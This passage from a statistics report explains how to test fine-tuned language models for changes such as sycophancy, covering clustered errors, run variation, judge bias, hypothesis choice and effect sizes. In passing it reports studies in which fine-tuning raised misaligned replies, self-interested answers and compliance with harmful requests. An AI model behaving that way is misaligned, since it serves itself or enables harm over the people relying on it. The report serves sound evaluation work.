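The analyst adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. If scores for different wordings of the same statement had a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the invented example would triple, raising the standard error to 2.3 points and the p-value to about 0.08. If all five wordings always gave the same result, the 1,000 prompts would provide no more information than 200.

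The threefold increase that Miller found was on DROP, a reading test. The ratio of clustered to ordinary error was 1.88 on MGSM, which has each maths problem in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios apply to single scores. The ratio for a difference between two models could be higher or lower, so a developer has to calculate it from the actual data.

Kaplan treated the six wordings of each self-interest question as one unit, which left 30 independent units instead of 180. The intervals came from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample at random and records how much the result varies. Each redraw kept all six wordings of a question together. Repeated replies to one prompt also need to be grouped, because ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts are not 10,000 independent observations. Chandrahas built an option for this into the *evalci* software.

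The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average can be unreliable for small samples, because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept the interval for benchmarks with thousands of examples. But they found that it is usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, and they advise against using it below a few hundred examples. Wang considers it adequate above about 100.

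The usual 95% interval is unreliable for rare failures at any of these sizes. If a model passes all of 50 invented prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, an alternative that *evalci* includes, runs from 0% to about 7%. With 3 failures in 1,000 prompts, the usual interval extends below zero, which is impossible, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 0.9%.

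Paired comparisons have the same weakness when the models rarely disagree. If, out of 1,000 prompts, a fine-tuned model passes 7 that the base model failed and fails 1 that the base model passed, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.03. An exact calculation, which counts the possible splits of those eight disagreements, gives 0.07. Chandrahas's software uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both frequentist and Bayesian alternatives to the normal approximation, and have published a small library for the Bayesian ones. The invented example has 180 disagreements, which is more than enough for the standard method.

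### Adding the training run

The standard error of 1.34 points suits the checkpoint claim. Suppose the developer also wants to make a recipe claim, and knows that the true effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run, the standard error for the recipe claim is

$$SE_{\text{recipe}} = \sqrt{1.34^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.41$$

The p-value rises to about 0.10, and the 95% interval now runs from −8.7 to +0.7 points. The claim about the checkpoint still holds, but the same 4-point fall is no longer statistically significant evidence for the claim about the recipe.

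The next table shows how different kinds of extra data would change the two standard errors in the invented example.

| Invented design | Checkpoint claim (points) | Recipe claim (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 reply each, 1 run | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 replies each, 1 run | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 reply each, 1 run | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 reply each, 4 runs | 1.3 for each checkpoint | 1.6 |

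The earlier hypothetical comparison with a control fine-tune, which found a 1-point difference, is subject to chance variation in two training runs instead of one. If each recipe's results vary by 2 points between runs, the standard error of that difference is about 3.1 points, and the interval for the ingredient's effect runs from a 7.1-point improvement to a 5.1-point deterioration.

This depends heavily on the assumption that the developer knows the run-to-run variation. One run gives no information about it, and a few runs give little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three Greek runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A developer who estimates the variation from three runs must also use a wider margin, about 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96.

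### How large run-to-run variation is

Published measurements of this variation differ a great deal. The three Greek runs are at the high end, with scores spread over nearly 8 points. The models in that study always gave their most likely reply, so the spread came from training, not from random sampling of replies. Two of the runs gave nearly the same results. The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks more like an occasional failed run than even scatter around an average. If so, a standard deviation describes the variation poorly, and a p-value based on the bell curve could mislead.

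Other properties of the same three models hardly differed. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The steady length is better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek was at its maximum and had little room to vary. A developer therefore can't assume that a training recipe with unstable accuracy also has an unstable sycophancy rate, or the reverse.

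Kaplan found that runs with different seeds agreed closely on the behaviour of interest. Two fine-tunes of Qwen on entirely harmful advice worsened the self-interest results by 12.1 and 12.4 points with reasoning on. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the results worsened by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Two runs can agree by chance, and each estimate had a margin of error of several points, so the run-to-run standard deviation could still be 2 points.

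In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some biases were stable, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. This is probably the closest published parallel to sycophancy, and it suggests that an average over many behaviours can hide a few very unstable ones.

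The most precise estimates come from image classifiers, which are much cheaper to train. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained nine combinations of model and dataset 50 times each. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points. Huang also randomly split 50 runs of one model into two groups of 25 and compared them as if they were different models, using information from the training logs to adjust the 95% intervals for the difference between the groups. On average, the intervals included zero in 94.8% of splits. The method therefore works with many runs, though the small standard deviations may not apply to language models.

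Even variation this small can lead to a false claim about a training recipe if the supposed effect is also small. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. With their original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items by 1 point, with a 95% interval of −2.0 to −0.1 that excluded zero. They then repeated the training at four training-set sizes with three new seeds. The average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, so the benefit of more data had disappeared.

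The new seeds had standard deviations of only 0.12 to 0.38 points. At 2,000 examples, the three new runs had a standard deviation of 0.12, but the original run had an error rate of 4.9%, almost a full point above their average. Evidently, three runs can agree closely even when another run would give a quite different result. The study's larger effect, the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting alone, was more robust. The best prompt without fine-tuning had an error rate of 6.2%, well above the average for the fine-tuned models at every size.

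Wang tested whether pairs of models that differed only in their training seed would differ significantly more often than expected by chance. They did on one question-answering benchmark, but on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they differed significantly less often than expected. A single figure for run-to-run variation therefore cannot replace repeated runs of the training recipe being studied, scored on the behaviour being studied.

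### When scoring errors cancel

Scorers also make mistakes, and some matter much more than others. Kaplan had the scoring model label 600 replies a second time, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Inconsistent scoring accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and randomness in the tested models' replies accounted for most of the rest. The effect of random scoring errors, like that of randomness in the replies, shrinks as more prompts are added. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better scorer.

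Systematic errors don't shrink. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a share *f* of good replies and wrongly passes a share *m* of bad ones. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

If the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for both models, *f* cancels when the developer subtracts one model's measured rate from the other's. Kaplan relies on this cancellation and points out the main exception, a change limited to behaviour the judge can't detect. Even when *f* cancels, the measured difference can have the right direction but be too small, because it equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*. On a set of published medical answers, Kaplan's scorer accepted every correct answer but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.7.

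The judge's errors no longer cancel out if fine-tuning changes how often they occur. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly failed 4 more of every 100 replies from the base model than from the fine-tuned model, which created a false improvement. A larger sample would only make that improvement look more certain.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos encountered several real cases, including the common-sense loss that became a gain once they constrained the answer format. In another, their fine-tuned Qwen scored 83.3 on the Greek maths questions and its base model scored 92.9, but the fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line on 18.2% of them, against 3.3% for the base. Among replies that included the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8 and the base 96.0. That comparison may overstate the fine-tuned model's ability if it tended to omit the line on harder questions, but format clearly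 explains much of the gap. In a grammar test, a software bug left a stray marker at the start of some correct answers from the fine-tuned Gpt-OSS model, and the judge failed them for it. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss from fine-tuning into a gain.

Ordinary standard errors also leave out variation from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that a different judge model or a differently worded instruction can change results enough to reverse a conclusion. Using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model replies, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew. As with training runs, more data narrow the interval but don't reduce the error from using one particular judge, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

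According to Kaplan's account of this work, standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the invented example, the correct standard error would be 2.2 to 3.3 points, and the checkpoint claim would no longer be significant either. That is probably too pessimistic when one judge scores both models, because part of the judge's error cancels.

A developer can check how much of the judge's error cancels by having people label a random sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The developer then compares the judge's error rates on the two samples. Kaplan's human and AI reviewers agreed with the scorer on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but a single agreement rate doesn't show whether the scorer's error rates are the same for two models. The samples also need to be fairly large. With 100 good replies from each model,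 the difference between two error rates of about 5% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the check could miss a bias nearly as large as the 4-point effect.

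## Choosing the null hypothesis

A p-value is calculated for one particular null hypothesis. In the invented example, the p-value of 0.003 is for the hypothesis that the average effect is exactly zero, and the same counts give different p-values for other hypotheses. The table lists four possible null hypotheses and the claim that rejecting each would support. The last column again assumes that the true effect varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points.

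| Null hypothesis | Claim if the developer rejects it | p-value for the checkpoint | p-value for the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' replies have the same distribution | Something about the replies changed | needs the text of the replies | needs text from several runs |
| The average effect is zero | The failure rate changed | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| The effect is not an improvement | The failure rate fell | 0.001 | 0.048 |
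| The improvement is at most 2 points | The failure rate fell by more than 2 points | 0.07 | 0.20 |

To claim an improvement, a developer has to reject the hypothesis that there was none. The stronger claim that the improvement is worthwhile requires rejecting the hypothesis that it was too small to matter.

### Testing whether the replies differ at all

A model's output distribution is the full set of probabilities it gives to every possible reply. Nobody can list them all, so tests of whether two distributions are identical work from samples of text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a method for any change to a prompt or a model. For one prompt and one fine-tuned model, it has four steps:

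1. The analyst collects *k* replies from the base model and *k* from the fine-tuned model.
2. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the analyst scores pairs of replies for similarity. One set of scores compares base replies with each other, which shows how much replies vary when nothing has changed. Another set compares base replies with fine-tuned ones.
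3. The analyst measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when both sets are spread in the same way.
4. The analyst pools all 2*k* replies, deals them at random into two new groups of *k* and repeats the calculation. After *B* such shuffles,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

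If the two distributions were identical, it would not matter which model wrote which reply, and the real grouping would look like any random one. If 29 of 999 shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the real one, p is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The analyst shuffles replies instead of similarity scores because each reply contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to answer in a role. They expected medical roles to make little difference and roles such as comedian or child to make more. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant, but five of the eight tests of other roles were. Smaller models did not show this pattern. Gemma-2-9B's replies changed significantly for three of the four medical roles and for none of the non-medical ones. The researchers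 conclude that smaller models are less robust. However, with 72 tests, three or four would be significant by chance even if no role had an effect.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare wording instead of meaning. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to open models through an API (a service that other software can call) really serve the published model. Their similarity score for two replies to the same prompt counts the positions at which both have the same token, and their distance between two models is

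$$\text{distance} = \bar{s}_{PP} + \bar{s}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{s}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{PP}$ and $\bar{s}_{QQ}$ are the average similarities among replies from the same model, and $\bar{s}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between replies from different models. If the models are identical, the distance differs from zero only by chance. The analyst can get a p-value by shuffling, as before, or by repeatedly comparing the reference model with itself.

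In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 snippets of Wikipedia and sampled an average of ten 50-token continuations of each. For half of the altered models, the test detected the change at least 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) and watermarking (nudging word choice so that software can later recognise the text). In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models, and the test flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released.

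The same test can detect very light training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples at a low learning rate, then asked it to continue Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with programming. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the difference more than half the time.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can detect even smaller changes by using token probabilities. The researchers send a model the single letter "x", record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply, and average these over ten requests. They then compare the averages from two models with a permutation test. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning. Across 290 slightly altered versions of five models, it measured a larger difference for a changed model than for an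 unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. LoRA, an adapter-based form of fine-tuning, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count changes in software and hardware as well as changes in weights, since any of these could affect users. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise treats any observable deviation from the declared model, including a hidden prompt, as grounds for rejection. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), controlled experiments have found that the program running a model can alter its output even when the weights and settings stay fixed. A developer who runs the base model on one server and the fine-tuned model on another might therefore reject the null hypothesis of identical distributions even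 if training had no effect.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is even harder to interpret. Rauba and colleagues also compared eight models with GPT-4, and only two differed significantly. The other six had p-values between 0.10 and 0.67, and they included GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. GPT-2 clearly doesn't answer medical questions the way GPT-4 does, so the test must have had too few replies, or too coarse a measure, to show the difference.

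The result can also depend on the choice of measure. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with other measures of the distance between the two sets of scores, the number of significant roles ranged from two out of eight to all eight. With one embedding model, three roles were significant, and with each of three others, all eight were. The ranking of roles was more stable, with comedian and child usually near the top. An analyst who rejects "identical distributions" has therefore rejected only the narrower hypothesis that the replies are equally similar by one particular measure.

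### When the wording changes but the behaviour doesn't

Suppose that in the invented example the fine-tuned model starts its corrections with "Actually", while the base model usually started them with "In fact". With enough replies, a test of wording would reject the null hypothesis that the two models' distributions are identical, with a tiny p-value, even if both models flattered users equally often.

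Gao and colleagues checked how closely their distance between models' text tracked differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in those differences. Some pairs of models wrote very different text but had similar scores, often because both solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one model wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

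A test of meaning has a similar difficulty. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on a patient's heart disease risk, then changed details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, or details that should, such as cholesterol. When they allowed 5% of the irrelevant changes to give significant results, only 23% of the relevant changes did so, even for the best of eight models. The rate was low partly because models ignored important details, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. Even so, a significant shift in meaning was poor evidence of a medically relevant one.

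Even a difference in the behaviour of interest can come from something trivial. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time, rising to 94.8% when they wrote his initials with full stops. With 168,700 replies to each version, the p-value was practically zero. The paper gives the second prompt in two forms, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man", so punctuation may not explain the whole gap. Either way, anyone asking the question would regard the two prompts as equivalent.

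Their remedy is to widen the null hypothesis. The analyst collects several harmless rewordings of a prompt and estimates the rate of "yes" for each. A new prompt counts as different only if its rate differs from the closest of these rates by more than a set tolerance. Adding rewordings covers more of the harmless variation but makes real differences harder to detect. Gao and colleagues similarly accepted two versions of each Llama model as genuine, one at full precision and one at half, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

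A developer could apply this idea to training by treating several control fine-tunes as the harmless variations. Suppose five controls fail on between 27% and 31% of the prompts. The fine-tuned model's 26% is only 1 point below the lowest control, so ordinary fine-tuning could still explain it. Rejecting this wider null hypothesis would be more useful than rejecting identical distributions, because it would support the claim that the ingredient did something that fine-tuning on ordinary replies does not.

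Gao and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to test a single feature of each reply, such as whether it passes, so that wording no longer matters. This null hypothesis is still stricter than "the average effect is zero", because it requires the two models to have the same chance of failing on each prompt. Suppose again that 100 of the base model's 1,000 verdicts change when it answers the prompts a second time. If fine-tuning had left every prompt's chance of failure unchanged, the two models would also disagree on about 100 prompts. They disagree on 180, far more than luck would explain.

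This would still be true if the 180 disagreements had split 90 each way, for an average effect of zero. A developer who tested only the average would then miss that fine-tuning had helped with some prompts and harmed others. A test of the average is right for a claim about the overall failure rate, but it can't show that every kind of prompt is safe.

### Zero effect, no improvement or too little improvement

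For claims about the average, the developer subtracts the improvement that the null hypothesis allows, *m*, from the observed improvement and divides by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{4 - m}{1.34}$$

With *m* = 0, *z* is about 3. A two-sided test counts results at least this extreme in either direction and gives a p-value of 0.003. A one-sided test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is zero or a deterioration, counts only improvements at least this large, which halves the p-value to about 0.001. Both tests reject their null hypotheses by a wide margin, so the choice between them makes no practical difference for the checkpoint.

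The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test does matter for the recipe. With a standard error of 2.41 points, the one-sided p-value is 0.048 and the two-sided p-value is 0.096. At the 0.05 level, a developer can call the recipe's improvement statistically significant only with the one-sided test, although the evidence is the same for both tests.

A one-sided p-value is valid only if the developer chose the direction before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could test for improvement when the failure rate falls and for deterioration when it rises. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, so a fine-tune with no effect would give a significant result about 10% of the time.

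Even though nobody fine-tunes a model to make it more sycophantic, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test depends on what the developer would have done if the failure rate had risen by 4 points. If the developer would have reported the rise as a significant deterioration, the test must allow for changes in both directions, and the right p-value is 0.096. A developer committed to a one-sided test would have had to report the rise as "no significant improvement", with a p-value of about 0.95. That is a poor way to describe a possible harm, which is a good reason to use two-sided tests by default.

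A developer who rejects an effect of zero with a two-sided test may also say which way the failure rate moved, because a two-sided test at the 0.05 level amounts to two one-sided tests at 0.025 each.

Published results don't always make clear whether a test was one-sided or two-sided. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.0037 for the 3.5-point gap between their two question-answering systems. That value is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about twice as large. They built their 95% interval, 1.4 to 5.7 points, from the same one-sided test, so it extends only 1.64 standard errors either side of the gap. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.9 to 6.1. A reader who wanted to know whether the better system leads by more than one point would conclude from the published interval that it does, but couldn't be sure from the usual interval, which includes smaller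 leads.

One-sided tests have an advantage if you want to read a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence*, showed that for a one-sided null, the p-value can fall within, or at the edge of, the range of probabilities that a Bayesian would get from reasonable priors. For a point null, where the effect is exactly zero, the p-value and the Bayesian probability can be very different.

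To claim a worthwhile improvement, the developer has to use a larger *m*, which is called a minimum-effect test. If improvements of 2 points or less don't matter, *m* is 2, *z* is 1.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.07. The developer can say that the checkpoint improved, but not that it improved by more than 2 points. With a 3-point margin, the p-value would be 0.23.

A minimum-effect test needs more data than a test against zero. If the true improvement is 4 points, power with 1,000 prompts falls from 85% to about 44% when the null hypothesis changes from zero improvement to an improvement of at most 2 points. A developer who reports only that they ruled out zero may have tested the stronger claim without success, or may not have tested it.

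In the invented example, the largest margin the developer could reject at the 0.05 level is 1.8 points. The developer can legitimately report this figure as a lower limit on the improvement, even after seeing the data. But it would be misleading to choose 1.5 points as the smallest effect that matters after seeing the results, and then announce that the model had passed. The p-value would be calculated correctly (about 0.03), but the margin would be based on the model's results instead of what users need.

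### Can an effect be exactly zero?

Some critics see no use in testing a point null because they think it is always false. The psychologists Jacob Cohen and Paul Meehl and the statisticians John Tukey and Andrew Gelman have made versions of this argument. Meehl held that in studies of people, almost everything correlates with everything else to some degree. Tukey thought that any two treatments differ if measured to enough decimal places. On this view, a significant result mainly shows that the sample was large enough to detect a difference, and researchers should ask about the direction and size of the effect instead.

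The argument seems even stronger for language models. Training changes the weights, which alters the probabilities of practically every reply. This happens in practice, as shown by the tests that detected a single step of fine-tuning, or detected training on code by using text unrelated to code. All these changes are very unlikely to cancel out and leave exactly the same failure rate over all the prompts users might write. With enough prompts, even a small effect would become significant, although a developer in the invented example would need about 1.4 million prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 percentage points.

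Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, doubt that any null hypothesis is exactly true. For example, they say vitamin C surely has some effect on the common cold, however minuscule. Even where a true effect of zero is believable, as with extrasensory perception, small biases in the experiment would usually keep the measured effect away from zero. A slightly biased judge would do the same in a test of sycophancy.

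But they argue that a point null is often a good approximation to the more sensible hypothesis that the effect is negligibly small. The approximation changes p-values between about 0.1 and 0.001 by no more than 10% if "negligible" means within roughly a quarter to a seventh of a standard error of zero. In the invented example, the limit is about 0.2 points, so the developer's p-value of 0.003 is also good evidence against any effect smaller than 0.2 points in either direction.

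The approximation gets worse as the sample grows, because the standard error shrinks while the size of a negligible effect stays the same. Suppose the developer still regards 0.2 points as negligible, but uses 10,000 prompts and finds a fall of 0.9 points. The p-value is 0.03 against an effect of exactly zero and 0.054 against an effect within 0.2 points of zero. With a million prompts, the point null would be a good approximation only if negligible effects were smaller than about a hundredth of a point. Large evaluations should therefore use a null hypothesis with a stated margin.

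In a published comment, Casella and Berger (1987; Roger Berger, not James) object to using the approximation in Bayesian tests. A point null with a prior probability of one half can be replaced by an interval around it only if the analyst already believes strongly that the effect is close to zero. This objection doesn't affect the p-values above, but it means the prior needs its own justification.

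A point null can also be exactly true, because training can fail. Developers often save the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. If the adapter fails to load and no error message appears, the developer compares the base model with itself. The true effect is then zero, and any gap between the failure rates comes from the randomness of replies. In the invented example, such a failure would produce about 100 disagreements between the models, so the 180 observed are good evidence that the adapter loaded. Comparing the probabilities of first tokens would take less computation, though an adapter that changes the model only slightly might be hard to detect even when it had loaded.

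An effect of exactly zero is more plausible for a claim about training recipes than for one about individual checkpoints. Suppose a bug removes the corrective replies from the training data, so the new recipe is just the control recipe with a different random seed. Any two checkpoints will have different weights and, almost certainly, slightly different failure rates, but the two recipes have exactly the same average failure rate over repeated runs. The argument that training always changes the weights doesn't apply here, because it concerns individual checkpoints.

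Critics of the point null are probably right that nearly every fine-tune that runs as intended changes the failure rate at least slightly. A developer who rejects the null therefore learns little about whether anything changed, but does learn that the data are precise enough to show which way the failure rate moved. Testing the null is also a useful check on whether the training happened at all.

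### The burden of proof

A null hypothesis stands until someone produces enough evidence to reject it. When a developer wants to announce that a model has become less sycophantic, a null hypothesis of "no improvement" protects users from false claims. A developer who tests on too few prompts will usually fail to reject it, and so has a reason to collect more data.

The same default favours the developer when the test is for harm. Suppose the developer uses 100 prompts to test whether the fine-tuning made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. If the models disagree as often as in the earlier 100-prompt run, the test would miss a true deterioration of 4 points about 84% of the time, and the developer would pass by reporting "no significant increase in harmful replies". A test with fewer prompts would be even easier to pass.

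The audit by Gao and colleagues shows how much such a default can miss. They presumed that each company served the genuine model, and flagged an endpoint only if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected that hypothesis at the 0.01 level. This protects honest companies from false accusations. But in simulated tests on ordinary text like that in the audit, even with a laxer threshold of 0.05, they caught a watermarked Llama-3.1 8B only 32% of the time and a version quantised to 8 bits only 7% of the time. The 20 endpoints that passed may therefore include altered models.

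The alternative is to presume harm, with a null hypothesis that the failure rate rose by at least some margin. The developer then has to reject this hypothesis, using a non-inferiority test, before releasing the model. Drug regulators similarly put the burden of proof on the maker when they require evidence that a generic medicine delivers its active ingredient much as the original does.

If developers have to show that training did no harm, they no longer benefit from running small tests, and a developer with a harmless fine-tune gains by running a larger one. Finding no change in the failure rate on 100 prompts only rules out a rise of more than about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points on 1,000 prompts.

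However, some harmless models will fail the test for lack of data, especially if the margin is tight and good prompts are scarce. That may be acceptable when the behaviour being tested is dangerous, but excessive when it is a slight change of tone. It is reasonable to test different claims about the same model differently. The developer in the invented example could have to show that sycophancy fell by more than 2 points and that harmful replies did not rise by more than 1 point. Someone has to set both margins before the results arrive, preferably not the person who hopes to release the model.

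## Expressing the size of a change

So far, this report has given margins and results in percentage points. The same counts also give a ratio, an odds ratio and several other figures, some of which make the change sound much larger than others.

### Five figures for one result

In the invented example, the failure rate fell from 30% to 26%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
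|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 26 − 30 | −4 points | How many fewer failures are there per 100 prompts? |
| Risk ratio | 26 / 30 | 0.87 | What fraction of the old failure rate remains? |
| Odds ratio | (26/74) / (30/70) | 0.82 | By what factor did the odds of failing change? |
| Cohen's *h* | 2 arcsin √0.30 − 2 arcsin √0.26 | 0.09 | How large is the change on a scale that stretches near 0% and 100%? |
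| Prompts per failure avoided | 1 / 0.04 | 25 | How many prompts does it take to avoid one failure, on balance? |

The odds of failing are failures divided by passes. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models because they have no upper limit, but readers often mistake them for risk ratios. Here, that mistake would make a 13% fall in failures look like an 18% fall. Software for paired data can also report a different odds ratio, 0.64 (70/110), which uses only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed.

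Jacob Cohen designed *h* so that a given value is about equally easy to detect at any failure rate when the two samples are independent. His convention treats 0.2 as a small effect, and 0.09 is less than half that. The convention doesn't measure whether users would notice the change. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, also warn that the conventional sizes can be wildly optimistic expectations when most improvements are incremental.

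Medical researchers call the last measure the number needed to treat. It is easy to picture, but its interval is hard to interpret when the evidence is weak. The checkpoint's interval converts to between about 15 and 70 prompts per failure avoided. The recipe's interval includes zero, so it runs from one failure avoided per 11 prompts, through no effect, to one extra failure per 140 prompts.

A developer should lead with the difference and give both failure rates beside it. Readers can convert the difference directly into a number of failures and use the two rates to calculate other measures of the change. The same sentence should also give the relative change. In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) recommends that trial reports give both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, with their precision. For the invented checkpoint,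 the sentence would read: "Failures fell from 30% to 26%, by 4 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.6), which is 13% fewer failures (5% to 21%)."

### Near 0% and 100%

The measures disagree most when failures are very rare or very common. All the rows below are invented.

| Failure rate | Difference (points) | Risk ratio, failures | Risk ratio, passes | Odds ratio | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
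| 30% to 26% | −4 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 5% to 1% | −4 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2% to 1% | −1 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 99% to 98% | −1 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

A fall from 2% to 1% is a drop of one percentage point and also a halving. A headline that gave only the halving would leave readers unable to tell it from a fall from 60% to 30%. In the last row, failures hardly changed but passes doubled, so the developer could report a ratio of 0.99 or 2.00 for the same result. Switching from failures to passes only reverses the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, suggests calculating risk ratios for whichever outcome is less common, which in most safety tests is failure.

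In Kaplan's medical-advice experiment, which behaviour deteriorated more depends on the measure. With reasoning on, training Qwen entirely on harmful advice instead of correct advice raised failures on the self-interest questions from 3.4% to 15.5% and compliance with harmful requests from 21.4% to 37.7%. Compliance rose by more points (16 against 12), but failures on the self-interest questions rose by a larger factor (4.6 against 1.8). *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) shows that the ranking of medical treatments can likewise change depending on whether researchers use the risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio.

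The multiple also depends on the comparison model. Kaplan also reports a threefold rise in compliance from the unmodified model's 13%, but compliance less than doubled relative to the control's rate. The earlier caveats about the small set of requests and about test recognition apply to all these measures.

Large multiples are easiest to get when the starting rate is tiny. Kaplan cites an earlier study by Dickson in which fine-tuning nine open models on insecure code raised their rate of misaligned replies from 0.07% to 0.68%. This is nearly a tenfold increase, but a rise of only 0.6 percentage points, or about one extra misaligned reply in every 160.

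A low starting failure rate also limits what a test can show. A base model that fails 3% of the time can't improve by 4 points. This is called a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end. Comparing improvements in points would make a training method look weak on good models and strong on bad ones. One remedy is to divide the change by the room for change, as Domingues and colleagues did for deteriorations. For improvements, this gives the share of failures removed, which is 13% in the invented example. When the base model hardly ever fails, no measure helps much, and the developer needs harder prompts.

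### Net change and turnover

The 4-point improvement is a net figure. Of the 1,000 verdicts, 180 changed, 110 for the better and 70 for the worse. This 18% turnover can't be worked out from the failure rates, which would be the same if 40 prompts had improved and none had worsened, or if 300 had improved and 260 had worsened.

Losses can be divided by all the prompts or only by those that the base model passed. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the second, which gives the share of good behaviour that training removed. Here, training broke 70 of the 700 passes (10%) and fixed 110 of the 300 failures (37%). The same result can also be reported as a net improvement of 4 points.

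Whether gains make up for losses depends on what the prompts measure. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out that knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and counted gains and losses question by question. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, led to substantial gains in maths, while the greatest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge.

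Some turnover is only luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess right once and wrong the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost this way as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

where *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the error rate afterwards. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, the formula gives 3%. This is probably too low, because it treats guessing before and after training as independent. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, it guesses on 40% of them, gets 10% right by luck, and then gets three-quarters of those wrong, which makes 7.5%.

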